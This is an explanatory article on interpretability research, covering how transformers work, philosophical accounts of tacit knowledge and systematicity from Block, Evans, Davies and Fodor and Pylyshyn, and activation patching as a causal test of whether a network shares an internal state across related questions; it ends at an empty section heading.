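# Shared Internal States in Neural Networks: How Causal Tests Tell Them from Memorised Answers

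## Background: what an internal state is, and why behaviour does not reveal it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers adjusted during training, so no programmer writes down the steps that lead from an input to an output. Interpretability research tries to recover those steps from the trained network. A standing problem in the field is how to explain why a network answers many related questions correctly. The network may compute one internal state and use it for all the questions, or it may have stored each answer separately during training, in which case the answers agree with one another only because the training data did. Both kinds of network can give the same answers, so researchers change something inside the network while it runs and record which outputs change. Most of this work concerns large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT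 and Claude and whose standard architecture is the transformer, introduced in 2017.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". To write longer text, the model picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

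*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) divides a transformer into three parts. The first is an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that also marks a point in a space with one dimension per number (512 in the original transformer). The model adds information about the token's position in the text to this vector. The second part is a stack of blocks, from 12 in small models to 96 in the largest version of GPT-3 and more in some later systems. The third is an unembedding matrix, which turns a vector into scores for tokens.

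Each block has two components. One is a set of attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. In the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the next word depends on what "it" refers to, so the vector at "it" needs information about the chicken and the road. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then scores every position up to and including "it" by taking the dot product of the query at "it" with the key at that position. The dot product is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. After some rescaling, the softmax function turns the scores into positive proportions that sum to one, and the head outputs the average of the values, weighted by those proportions. If "chicken" and "road" score much higher than the other positions, the output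 consists mostly of their values.

The other component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list (2,048 numbers in the original transformer), applies a simple function such as setting every negative number to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each number in the longer list is the output of one neuron.

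Each component reads the vector at a position, computes something and adds the result back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the transformer in terms of this running total, called the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. In the early blocks, the stream mostly represents the current token. In the late blocks, it usually represents the next token, because the model is trained to predict it.

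The unembedding matrix then converts the final vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose "Paris", "London" and "Rome" were the only candidates and had logits of 5, 3 and 1. The softmax raises the constant e to each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

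### Weights, activations and directions

All the matrices in this calculation consist of weights, which training fixes. One MLP layer of the original transformer has about 2.1 million weights, in two matrices of 512 by 2,048, and applies the same weights to every input at every position. The 2,048 neuron outputs it computes for a particular token are activations, which change with the token and its context. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in a later draft of their textbook that a prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights.

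An internal state is all or part of an activation, which is what the network computes at a particular place during a particular run. Each run computes its own activations, but two runs share a state if the same place holds the same value in both and the same later components use that value.

To find where an activation carries a given piece of information, researchers more often look for a direction, a line through the space of activations, than for a single entry of the vector, because nothing in training forces a network to keep each piece of information in its own entry. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the residual stream has three entries, and four prompts about landmarks produce the vectors below at the last token.

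| Prompt about | Activation | Amount along u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (7, 1, 2) | 5 |
| Louvre | (−1, 7, 3) | 5 |
| Colosseum | (3, −1, 2) | 1 |
| Trevi Fountain | (−1, 2, 3) | 1 |

No single entry separates Paris from Rome. The first is −1 for both the Louvre and the Trevi Fountain, the Eiffel Tower's second entry lies between those of the two Roman landmarks, and the third is 2 for one landmark and 3 for the other in each city. The direction u, however, separates the two cities. Since u has length one, the dot product of an activation with u measures how far the activation extends along u. For the Eiffel Tower, this is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 5.

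The same arithmetic lets us test whether the later layers get the city from this direction. Adding 4u, which is (2.4, 3.2, 0), to the Colosseum vector gives (5.4, 2.2, 2). Its amount along u is now 5, the Paris value, and everything at right angles to u is unchanged. If the later layers use this direction, the output should change as though the Colosseum were in Paris. If the output does not change, they get the city from somewhere else, no matter how clearly the table separates the two.

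A few directions together span a subspace, such as a plane. *Talking Heads* found that language models write information into small subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read it, and identified a three-dimensional one in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Single neurons can also be useful units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to break activations into more interpretable pieces.

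### One fact, twelve questions

Suppose someone asks a model a dozen questions about the Eiffel Tower. Some ask where it is, in different words. Others ask indirectly, such as which city's mayor would have a say in repainting it, or which city a visitor is in when they step out of its lift. The model answers "Paris" every time.

Two different arrangements would produce this record. In one, some layer writes the tower's location into the residual stream however the question is worded, and later components turn that state into an answer. The other is a lookup table, in which training has left twelve separate associations, each linking one wording to "Paris", and no state plays a part in more than one of them. Many intermediate arrangements are also possible, such as three states that serve four questions each.

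A network can store facts without being a lookup table in this sense. The difference is how many cases each stored item serves. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in transformers, explains a common reading of the MLP as a key-value store. In one version, each neuron has a key, a column of the first matrix, which the layer compares with the incoming vector. The neuron also has a value, a column of the second matrix, which the layer adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's response. A neuron whose key matched the Eiffel Tower under any wording would store the fact once and serve all twelve questions.

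The difference matters to anyone who plans to rely on the model. If its twelve answers come from a single state, it has a fair chance of answering a thirteenth question correctly, and one correction to that state affects every answer. If the answers are stored as twelve separate entries, correcting one leaves the other eleven unchanged.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. The set of all strings of sentences that a person could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines a large and clever team picking out the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party makes sense. The machine stores only these strings. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence,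 B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

This machine replies sensibly to whatever anyone types, yet Block credits it with only "the intelligence of a toaster". Block used it to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to any question. Since the machine has that capacity, Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows it lacks intelligence, and that its inner process is irrelevant. The problem of the twelve questions depends only on a weaker claim, that sensible replies do not determine the process behind them, and the machine establishes this whoever is right about intelligence.

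Block's machine would be too large to build. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour of conversation contains about a hundred sentences, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a claim about the concept of intelligence. But size matters more for actual language models, because no network with billions or even trillions of weights can store 10^1500 conversations. A model that can handle open-ended conversation therefore cannot work entirely like Block's machine.

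Twelve answers about one tower, however, take up almost no space. Block also mentions a hybrid that needs less storage. It combines a modest stock of recorded conversations with a set of tricks, and might do as well in such a test as most people would. A language model could likewise use general machinery for some tasks and a list of stored answers for others, so we have to ask separately for each behaviour which of the two produces it.

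A list much shorter than Block's can still pass a careless test. Mueller's (2026) university lecture *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II* shows a program that labels film reviews. It labels "The movie was great" as "Positive" and "I hated it" as "Negative". The program looks for the keywords "great", "good" and "love" for "Positive", and "bad", "worst" and "hate" for "Negative". It labels everything else "Positive", so it would give that label to "I wanted my money back".

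### What new inputs add

That last sentence exposes the program because it is not on the list, and testing on unfamiliar inputs is the natural way to detect a lookup table. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12. The table has no entry for 13 × 12, but a system that represents numbers and has a procedure for combining them should do better.

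One kind of unfamiliar input matters especially here. Compositional generalisation is the handling of new combinations of parts that were met in training only in other combinations. Suppose a network learns to carry out the commands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", and then receives "jump twice" for the first time. If it jumps two times, it has generalised compositionally. (The case of 13 × 12 is a little different, since the table contains no 13 in any combination.)

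Experiments of this sort have produced evidence against the idea that language models only look things up. Yetman discusses one in which Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on millions of games of the board game Othello, given only as lists of moves. Its next moves were legal up to 99.99% of the time. The researchers then retrained it with a quarter of the game tree removed from the data, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, many of which included positions that were not in its training data.

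In a second experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave a pre-trained model sixty examples pairing the numerical codes of colours with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three guesses 34% of the time, against a chance level of about 13%. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every pairing was new but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36%. Both scores are low, but the marking was strict enough to count "wine" as wrong for "dark red". The model did no worse after the rotation, which is evidence against a stored list of pairings.

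Yetman nonetheless thinks such tests are suggestive rather than diagnostic, and there are reasons to agree. Training text is so vast that it is hard to be sure an input is new. A table can also match inputs approximately. Yetman imagines an English-to-French translator that groups words by their letter pairs. "Kitty" is not in its table, but the translator groups it with "kitten" and correctly gives *chaton*. Yetman thinks such a system already has representations, because the groups stand for features of the input. That seems right, but those features concern only spelling. The same rule would also translate "kitchen" as *chaton*, because it shares three letter pairs with the entry for "kitten" and none with the entry for "cat". Success on "kitty" is therefore little evidence that anything inside the system corresponds to a young cat.

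New inputs can also share the quirk that the network relies on. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image classifier that labelled horses correctly because the horse pictures in its data carried a watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection and had the same watermark, so the test did not reveal the problem. Budding also raises a more general difficulty. The outputs of a network that sorts cats from dogs may fit a rule about pointed and floppy ears and a rule about slitted and round pupils equally well. Testing the network on an animal with floppy ears and slitted pupils would separate the two rules. But the rule that still fit would only describe what the network does, without identifying what inside the network causes it.

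Wrong answers don't show whether a model has a shared state either. Yetman points out that a traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost despite having the map. Similarly, a model that fails the thirteenth question about the Eiffel Tower may lack a shared state, or it may have one but not use it properly when answering that question.

### Why researchers reach inside

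Observing the activations without changing them gives partial evidence about a network's internal state. For example, researchers can apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at any layer, and *KnowledgeDebugger* describes how this ranks tokens by their closeness to the network's intermediate state. "Paris" might rank first for all twelve questions. But a state can carry information that the network never uses. Yetman remarks that the same map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, which has no bearing on how anyone finds the station.

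The remaining option is to change the internal state and observe the effect on behaviour. The philosopher Martin Davies gave a condition for when several behaviours count as having one cause, and the most common experiment is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a network into another. For example, a researcher might find a place in the network where replacing the state with one from a question about the Colosseum changes the answer to one of twelve Eiffel Tower questions from "Paris" to "Rome". The researcher would then make the same replacement in the same place for the other eleven. If all twelve answers depend on a single shared state, they should all change to "Rome", whereas if each answer is stored separately, only the first should change.

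## What it means for one state to explain several behaviours

Swapping a state and counting the answers that change is a sensible test only if there is some fact about which rule a system uses, beyond the facts about what it does. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there was such a fact about speakers of a language. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky had proposed that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language, meaning that its rules guide their speech even though they cannot state them. Quine objected in 1970 that many sets of rules describe the same speech. One grammar might build "the dog barked" by joining "the" to "dog" and then adding "barked". Another might join "dog" to "barked" and then put "the" in front. Both could allow the same sentences, so no sentence a speaker utters would be evidence for one over the other. Quine asked what could then make one of them the grammar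 the speaker follows.

The question is easy to answer for a program whose author wrote the rule into it. Budding's example is Cyc, an expert system from the 1980s that looks up statements and rules in a hand-built store. A trained neural network has no such store. It conforms to rules in the weak sense that its outputs match what they prescribe, but by Quine's argument it conforms to many sets of rules at once. Budding draws on the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies, who looked for an intermediate case, in which nobody has written the rule into the system but the rule describes what causes its behaviour.

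### Evans's hundred sentences

Evans set out the idea in 1981 with a tiny invented language, which Wright (1986) examines closely in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* The language has ten names and ten predicates, and each of its hundred sentences joins one predicate to one name. The name "a" stands for John and the predicate "F" means "is bald", so "Fa" means that John is bald.

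Suppose a language has a hundred sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. Two theories give the correct meaning of every sentence. One has a hundred axioms, each stating the meaning of one sentence. The other has twenty-one: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one stating that a sentence is true if the thing named has the property that the predicate expresses. Because the theories agree about every sentence, no conversation in the language could reveal which better describes a speaker.

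Evans argued that the two theories differ in what they take to cause the speaker's responses. Under the longer theory, the speaker has a hundred separate states, each causing the response to one sentence. Under the shorter theory, the speaker has twenty states, one for each word. Two of these states help cause the response to any given sentence, and each state helps cause the responses to ten sentences.

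The difference shows up in how speakers come to understand sentences and how they lose that understanding. A speaker with twenty states who has met "a" and "F" only in other sentences should understand "Fa" on first hearing it. If illness destroys that speaker's state for "a", they should stop understanding all ten sentences about John. If it also destroys the state for "F", they should lose nineteen sentences in total (ten for each word, minus the one that contains both). A speaker with a hundred states could lose "Fa" and still understand the other sentences.

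Evans thought that a full account of a speaker's brain would settle whether one state explains several of the speaker's behaviours. Wright replied that we would decide which account of the brain to accept by looking at which abilities speakers gain and lose together. Neural networks support Wright's view. Researchers can inspect every weight of a network they have trained, but they still have to find out which outputs change together before they can say what its parts do.

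Wright also noticed that the shorter theory has twenty-one axioms, but Evans described only twenty states. Evans had defined the state for "a" as a disposition: given any predicate that the speaker understands, the speaker will judge the sentence combining "a" with that predicate true if and only if John has the corresponding property. This definition already includes knowing how names and predicates combine, so no separate state corresponds to the twenty-first axiom. The definition is also circular, because Evans explained understanding a name in terms of understanding predicates, and vice versa.

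Davies took up the missing axiom in 1987. On his refined account, a speaker tacitly knows a theory if the pattern of shared causes behind the speaker's judgements mirrors the pattern in which the theory's derivations share axioms. The twenty-first axiom then describes something real only if one further state plays a part in the speaker's judgements about all hundred sentences. Changing the language would show whether it does. Suppose that joining a predicate to a name came to mean that the thing named *lacks* the property. A speaker with the further state could adjust with one revision, while a speaker who had the rule for combining built into each predicate would need ten.

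Another of Wright's objections still applies after the refinement. Someone could keep the list of a hundred axioms and add the claim that every sentence containing "a" depends on a single state. This would record the same causal facts without any axiom about the meaning of "a". The objection seems right, and it limits the answer to Quine. Causal evidence can show that ten sentences depend on one state, but not that the state has the content of one particular axiom rather than of some other description with the same structure.

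### Two readers, Syst and List

In a 1990 paper on whether neural networks can know rules, Davies stated the condition in a form that applies to any system. When several input-output pairs share a pattern, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern if the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them.

Two invented readers, Syst and List, illustrate what the condition requires. They pronounce the same 125 three-letter strings in the same way. The first letter of each string is b, f, h, l or r, the second is a, e, i, o or u, and the third is d, g, n, p or t. Syst has fifteen rules, each linking one letter to one sound, and reads "bat" by applying three of them. List has a separate entry for each string and reads "bat" by finding its entry. Syst uses each rule for 25 strings, because the other two letters can vary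 in 5 × 5 ways.

If Syst loses its rule for "b", it fails on all 25 strings that begin with "b" and still handles the other 100. If it also loses its rule for "a", it fails on 45 strings in total, because five strings contain both letters. If List loses its entry for "bat", it still handles "bad" and "bag". List could lose the same strings as Syst, but if it lost 25 entries at random, the chance that they would be exactly the strings that depend on one of Syst's rules is about one in 10^25.

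But damage is not always random. Suppose List keeps its entries in a notebook, with one page for each first letter. Tearing out the "b" page removes the same 25 strings that Syst loses with the "b" rule, although in List those strings share only a location, not a cause.

Revision is a better test than loss here. Suppose a teacher tells both readers that "bat" is now pronounced "vat". If Syst accepts this by revising its rule for "b", "bed" becomes "ved" and 23 other strings also change without further instruction. List changes one entry and still says "bed". However the notebook is arranged, writing a new sound beside "bat" doesn't change the other entries. Syst cannot change "bat" alone without adding a sixteenth item to store the exception.

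Davies's phrase "relative to that pattern" matters because many readers would fall between these two. One might store the 25 possible opening pairs, such as "ba" and "hi", and the five final letters. That reader would be systematic relative to final letters but not relative to first letters.

| | Syst | Reader of opening pairs | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored items | 15 | 30 | 125 |
| Items used for each string | 3 | 2 | 1 |
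| Strings lost with one item | 25 | 5 or 25 | 1 |
| Revisions needed to change "b" everywhere | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Fewest strings from which to learn all 125 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

Syst's five in the last row could be "bad", "hen", "lip", "fog" and "rut", which together use every letter once. If Syst can tell which part of the sound belongs to which letter, Syst can then pronounce the other 120 strings without being taught them. But once all three readers know all 125 strings, we can no longer tell the readers apart by their pronunciation.

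A reader's rules or entries correspond to a network's weights, and the states the reader passes through while reading a string correspond to activations. While reading "bat", Syst is in one state for each letter. Replacing the state for the first letter with the one Syst is in at the start of "rug" would make Syst say "rat". List has a single state that selects the entry for "bat", and replacing it with the one for "rug" would make List say "rug". The test therefore works the same way whether we change what a system stores or the states it is in while reading.

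### Why Davies thought that networks fail

Causal systematicity is one of Davies's three constraints on tacit knowledge of a rule. Another, semantic description, requires the inputs and outputs to stand for something, so that we can group them by meaning. Letters and sounds meet this requirement, and so do questions about the Eiffel Tower and the answer "Paris". Causal systematicity requires the members of such a group to share a cause as well.

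The remaining constraint, syntactic structure, concerns how that common cause comes into play. A mechanism can respond only to the physical properties of an input, because its meaning has no causal power apart from them. The inputs in a group must therefore have some physical property in common that engages the mechanism. In Syst's case, it is the shape of the letter "b" in first position. (Davies's "syntax" has nothing to do with grammar.)

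Davies argued that neural networks do not satisfy this constraint if their representations are distributed, meaning that a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing. He relied on an observation by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. We might try to isolate a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for "can without coffee" from its pattern for "can with coffee". If we do the same with "man with coffee" and "man without coffee", we get a different result. Davies concluded that no single pattern occurs in every input about coffee. Without such a pattern, nothing engages the same mechanism each time, so the network is not causally systematic and does not know the rule.

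The conclusion does not follow from the observation. Two activations can differ in every entry and still have the same value along some direction. The activations invented earlier for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, for example, both measured 5 along the direction u, so a later layer that responds only to the amount along u would treat them identically. Smolensky's observation rules out a common pattern over all the units, but not a common value along one direction. Only an experiment can show whether a particular network has such a value.

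### The argument from systematic abilities

Two years before Davies's paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued against connectionist theories of the mind by pointing to abilities that people and animals display. People who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and contrast it with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A person could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but nobody knows their native language in this way.

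Their explanation is that thoughts, like sentences, have parts. The thought that John loves the girl has the same constituents as the thought that the girl loves John, so whoever can think one can think the other. They argue that a connectionist network has no such constituents, only a collection of nodes, and the presence of one node implies nothing about which others exist. Such a network could therefore have any set of abilities. It could even be what they call a punctate mind, with seventy-four unrelated thoughts.

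List could know any subset of the 125 strings, so it has 2^125 possible repertoires, or about 4 × 10^37. Syst can know any subset of the fifteen rules, but it can read a string only if it knows the rules for all three letters. There are 31 ways to know at least one of the five letters in a given position, so Syst has 31 × 31 × 31 possible repertoires, plus the one in which it can't read any string, or 29,792 in all. For example, any reader like Syst that can read "bat", "bed" and "rut" can also read "bad", "but" and "ret".

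Systematicity in this sense is a property of a system's abilities, not of the process behind them, as causal systematicity is. Fodor and Pylyshyn infer the process from the abilities, arguing that a system with shared parts could hardly have gaps, while a system without them would have gaps everywhere unless it were lucky. This is a good argument about people, whose experience of a language is patchy, but it is much weaker for a network whose training data may have included every case, because a completed List has no gaps either.

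Fodor and Pylyshyn also accept that a network could implement an architecture with shared parts, but they object that nothing about networks requires it. They describe a network that infers P from both "P and Q and R" and "P and Q", and point out that a network that makes only one of these inferences is just as easy to build. So on their account, knowing that a system is a network does not tell us whether it works like Syst or like List.

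The later debate was mainly about people. *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* (2004) describes its main question as whether connectionists could explain systematic abilities without merely implementing the older kind of architecture. According to *Systematicity redux* (2009), some critics tried to give such an explanation, while others denied that thought is systematic or claimed not to understand the idea. For a trained network, we can ask whether that particular network has shared parts without deciding whether such parts are inevitable.

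### Whether nearness is enough

Budding argues that language models can satisfy Davies's constraints if we relax the one about syntactic structure. A model would then only need to map inputs with similar meanings to nearby regions of its vector space, rather than give them an identical property. Budding says the embedding layer does this, because training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, and such words tend to have similar meanings. Budding holds that this nearness lets the model recognise that two inputs are alike and guides it towards processing them similarly.

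Nearness does not guarantee a common cause. In an invented example, three wordings of a question about the Eiffel Tower are at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on a line, and three wordings of a question about the Brandenburg Gate are at 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. Inputs with the same meaning are close together and the two groups are far apart, as Budding's criterion requires.

Two networks both correctly answer "Paris" to three wordings of a question about the Eiffel Tower, where each wording is represented by a number. The first network uses a single unit that outputs 1 for any input below 2, with its output falling steadily to 0 at 4. The second uses three units, one for each wording, and any of them can produce "Paris". Each unit outputs 1 at exactly its own wording, and its output falls to 0 at a distance of 0.05 on either side. (Three ordinary MLP neurons can together make such a unit.) Disabling the first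 network's unit removes all three answers, but disabling one unit in the second network removes only one. If a new wording is at 1.15, the first network answers "Paris" and the second gives no answer.

The networks differ in how steeply their units respond. If a unit's output changes by at most K for each unit of distance, then two inputs a distance d apart produce outputs that differ by at most K × d. In the first network K is 0.5, so inputs 0.1 apart produce outputs within 0.05 of each other. In the second K is 20, so the limit is 2, which does not constrain outputs that range from 0 to 1. Nearby inputs are therefore likely to be processed in the same way when the later layers respond gradually, but their nearness does not show whether those layers do.

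The embedding layer is also an odd place to look for the grouping. A transformer's embedding matrix gives "coffee" the same row in "drinking coffee" as in "a cup of coffee", so the context that worried Davies enters only in the blocks that follow. The layer cannot group two whole questions about the same fact, because it handles one token at a time. If two differently worded questions end up close together in a later layer, the earlier processing that brought them together is part of what needs explaining. Words that appear in similar contexts can also differ in meaning. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same sentences, but a model has to treat them differently.

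Fodor and Pylyshyn had already objected to replacing sameness with similarity. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" stands for the same relation each time. If it stood for merely similar relations, someone would have to explain which kind of similarity makes the conclusion follow. It would not be enough for both relations to be transitive, meaning that if A is related to B and B to C, then A is related to C. "Slower than" and "furrier than" are both transitive, but nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are furrier than Ferraris".

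Budding acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm that similar inputs follow identical pathways. The case for tacit knowledge in language models rests mainly on an intervention by Meng and colleagues, who rewrote one stored fact and found that the change mostly carried over to paraphrases. Budding follows Davies in interpreting this result. Altering a common cause should change every output of the relevant type and no others, so a perfectly systematic network would score 100% on both counts. Nearness might explain how a network comes to have a common cause, but only evidence from interventions can show that it has one.

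### Distributed networks and lookup tables

Schröder objected in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998) that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as lookup tables. List fails the criterion because each string has its own cause. A distributed network can fail it because every weight contributes to every string, so no component affects all the strings with "b" and no others. But such a network might learn from a few examples and pronounce new strings correctly, which List cannot do, so it seems wrong to class them together.

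Schröder proposed a modified version of causal systematicity and connected it with the idea that one underlying property, which philosophers call a categorical base, can support many dispositions. The mobile electrons in copper, for instance, are the main reason it conducts both electricity and heat. Likewise, one underlying state in a network could support its handling of all the "b" strings, even if that state also supports its handling of many other strings. On this basis, Schröder distinguished whether a rule is psychologically real from whether that single rule has effects of its own, and allowed that a rule could be real without having separate effects.

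Wright had made a similar suggestion about speakers, comparing them to homing pigeons. Someone could write a program that would bring a pigeon home from any starting point, and the pigeon's brain might embody the information in that program without having a separate state for each of the program's axioms.

The repair handles distributed networks, but it is too permissive if it requires only a common base. Every network, including one that has memorised its answers, uses one set of weights for everything it does. If the whole set counted as the common base, every network would be systematic relative to every pattern. The base must therefore be something smaller that varies with the feature the inputs share, and changing it must change the outputs. A direction in activation space can meet that description even if every neuron contributes to it. Davies's condition can then apply to distributed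 networks, provided that "component" includes directions and subspaces as well as separate physical parts.

Schröder also rejected Davies's further argument that thought itself is causally systematic, on the grounds that it is circular. This criticism does not undermine the condition as a description of what an experiment should look for.

### Whether to call it knowledge

Evans and Davies both spoke of "tacit knowledge", but Evans denied that these states are beliefs. Wright reports that Evans compared them to a rat's avoidance of a food that once made it ill. A person who believes that a food is poisonous might avoid it, keep it from their family, feed it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else they believe and want. The rat only avoids the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that it is disposed to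 avoid it.

The speaker's state for the name "a" looks more like the rat's disposition. It contributes to judgements about what sentences containing "a" mean, and it is hard to think of a desire that would lead the speaker to use it for anything else. The philosopher Michael Dummett disagreed and held that speakers literally have implicit knowledge of the axioms. Wright suspects that Evans's argument against this view is decisive.

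Budding mentions other reasons to doubt that tacit knowledge counts as knowledge. On a traditional view, knowledge is justified true belief, and knowing the capital of France requires the concepts of France and of a capital. But a speaker can follow a grammatical rule without being aware of doing so or having the concepts needed to state the rule. Budding sets the dispute aside and keeps the term "tacit knowledge" because philosophers and AI researchers already use it.

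Whether one state causes all twelve answers about the Eiffel Tower does not depend on whether that state counts as knowledge. But the comparison with the rat suggests also testing whether the state contributes when the model plans a walking tour, corrects a mistaken tourist, or writes a story in which a character lies about where the tower is. A state that only helped the model complete sentences of the form "The Eiffel Tower is in" would resemble the rat's aversion. If the same state also contributed to these other tasks, there would be a better case for calling it knowledge.

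## Activation patching: swapping a state between two inputs

Anyone who changes a state inside a network has to choose a new value for it. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and random noise may put the network in a condition that no real input produces. Activation patching takes the new value from the same network's run on another prompt:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions match.
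2. Run the network on one of them, the source, and save its activations.
3. Run the network on the other, the base, and record the output.
4. Run the base again, but replace the activation at one place with the saved one. The place might be the output of one attention head, or the residual stream at one token after one layer.
5. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered state, and measure how far the output has moved towards the source's answer.

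Repeating the last two steps for other places shows where the difference between the prompts matters, but not where the features they share matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that keep track of the language. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the experiment tests. For this reason, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses two kinds of altered prompt, one that moves the correct answer to a different letter and one that changes the answer's content.

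### The indirect-object task

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject and appears twice, so giving the name that appears only once solves the task.

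The researchers measure performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. In a similar sentence from the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, the logits are 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". The difference is 2.74, so "Mary" gets e^2.74, or about 15 times, as much probability as "John". The subtraction cancels the effect of any component that raises both logits equally, such as one that detects that a name should come next. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

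The tutorial then patches between pairs such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" (the clean prompt) and the same sentence with "Mary gave" (the corrupted prompt). For both prompts, it measures the logit of the name that is correct for the clean prompt minus the logit of the other name. This difference averages 3.55 on the clean runs. It averages −3.55 on the corrupted runs because they use the same eight prompts with the roles exchanged.

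The normalised patching effect puts a patched run on a scale between these two:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The denominator is 3.55 − (−3.55) = 7.10. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that fully restores the clean answer scores 1. If a patch raised the logit difference to 2.13, it would score 5.68 / 7.10 = 0.8.

A patch can score 0.5 without restoring anything. If it breaks the model so that both names get equal logits, the logit difference is 0, which gives that score. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They still prefer the logit difference to the alternatives, as do Zhang and Nanda (2023) in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Zhang and Nanda object to using the probability of the right name because it can hide components that work against the right answer. That probability was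 already about 0.03 in their corrupted runs, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and using this measure they missed one of two such heads.

### Following the name through the network

The tutorial patches the residual stream at the start of each of the 12 layers and at each of the 15 token positions, which takes 180 patches. In the early layers, only the patch at the second mention of the subject restores the right answer, and it does so almost completely. In the late layers, only the patch at the final word, "to", restores it. The switch between these positions happens at layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero).

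Part of this result was inevitable because, as Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*, before the first layer the prompts differ only at the second mention of the subject, and after the last layer the model reads its prediction from the final position. The experiment showed that the information moves directly from the subject's second mention to the final position within two layers, without stopping at "gave" or "bag". Nanda also warns that the map tracks information about which name comes second but doesn't show what the network does with it.

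Each patch needs its own run, so patching every neuron in a large model one at a time takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches at once from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. The gradients measure how much the output would change with a small change in each activation. The estimate is decent for small pieces, such as one head's output, but poor for a whole residual stream.

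### Reading a state and using it

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. In the indirect-object task, a probe on the stream at the second mention of the subject could probably tell the two prompts apart even at layer 10, because the prompts differ at that token. Yet patching the stream there at layer 10 has almost no effect on the answer. The information is still present, but the layers that use it come before layer 10.

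A probe can't show causation, because it only records that an activation and a property go together. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. If a probe predicts refusals from one layer, an earlier layer may be causing both the refusals and the pattern the probe picks up. Patching the probed layer supports the stronger claim that changing the activation there changes refusals on the prompts tested. It does not establish that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

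### Restoring and damaging

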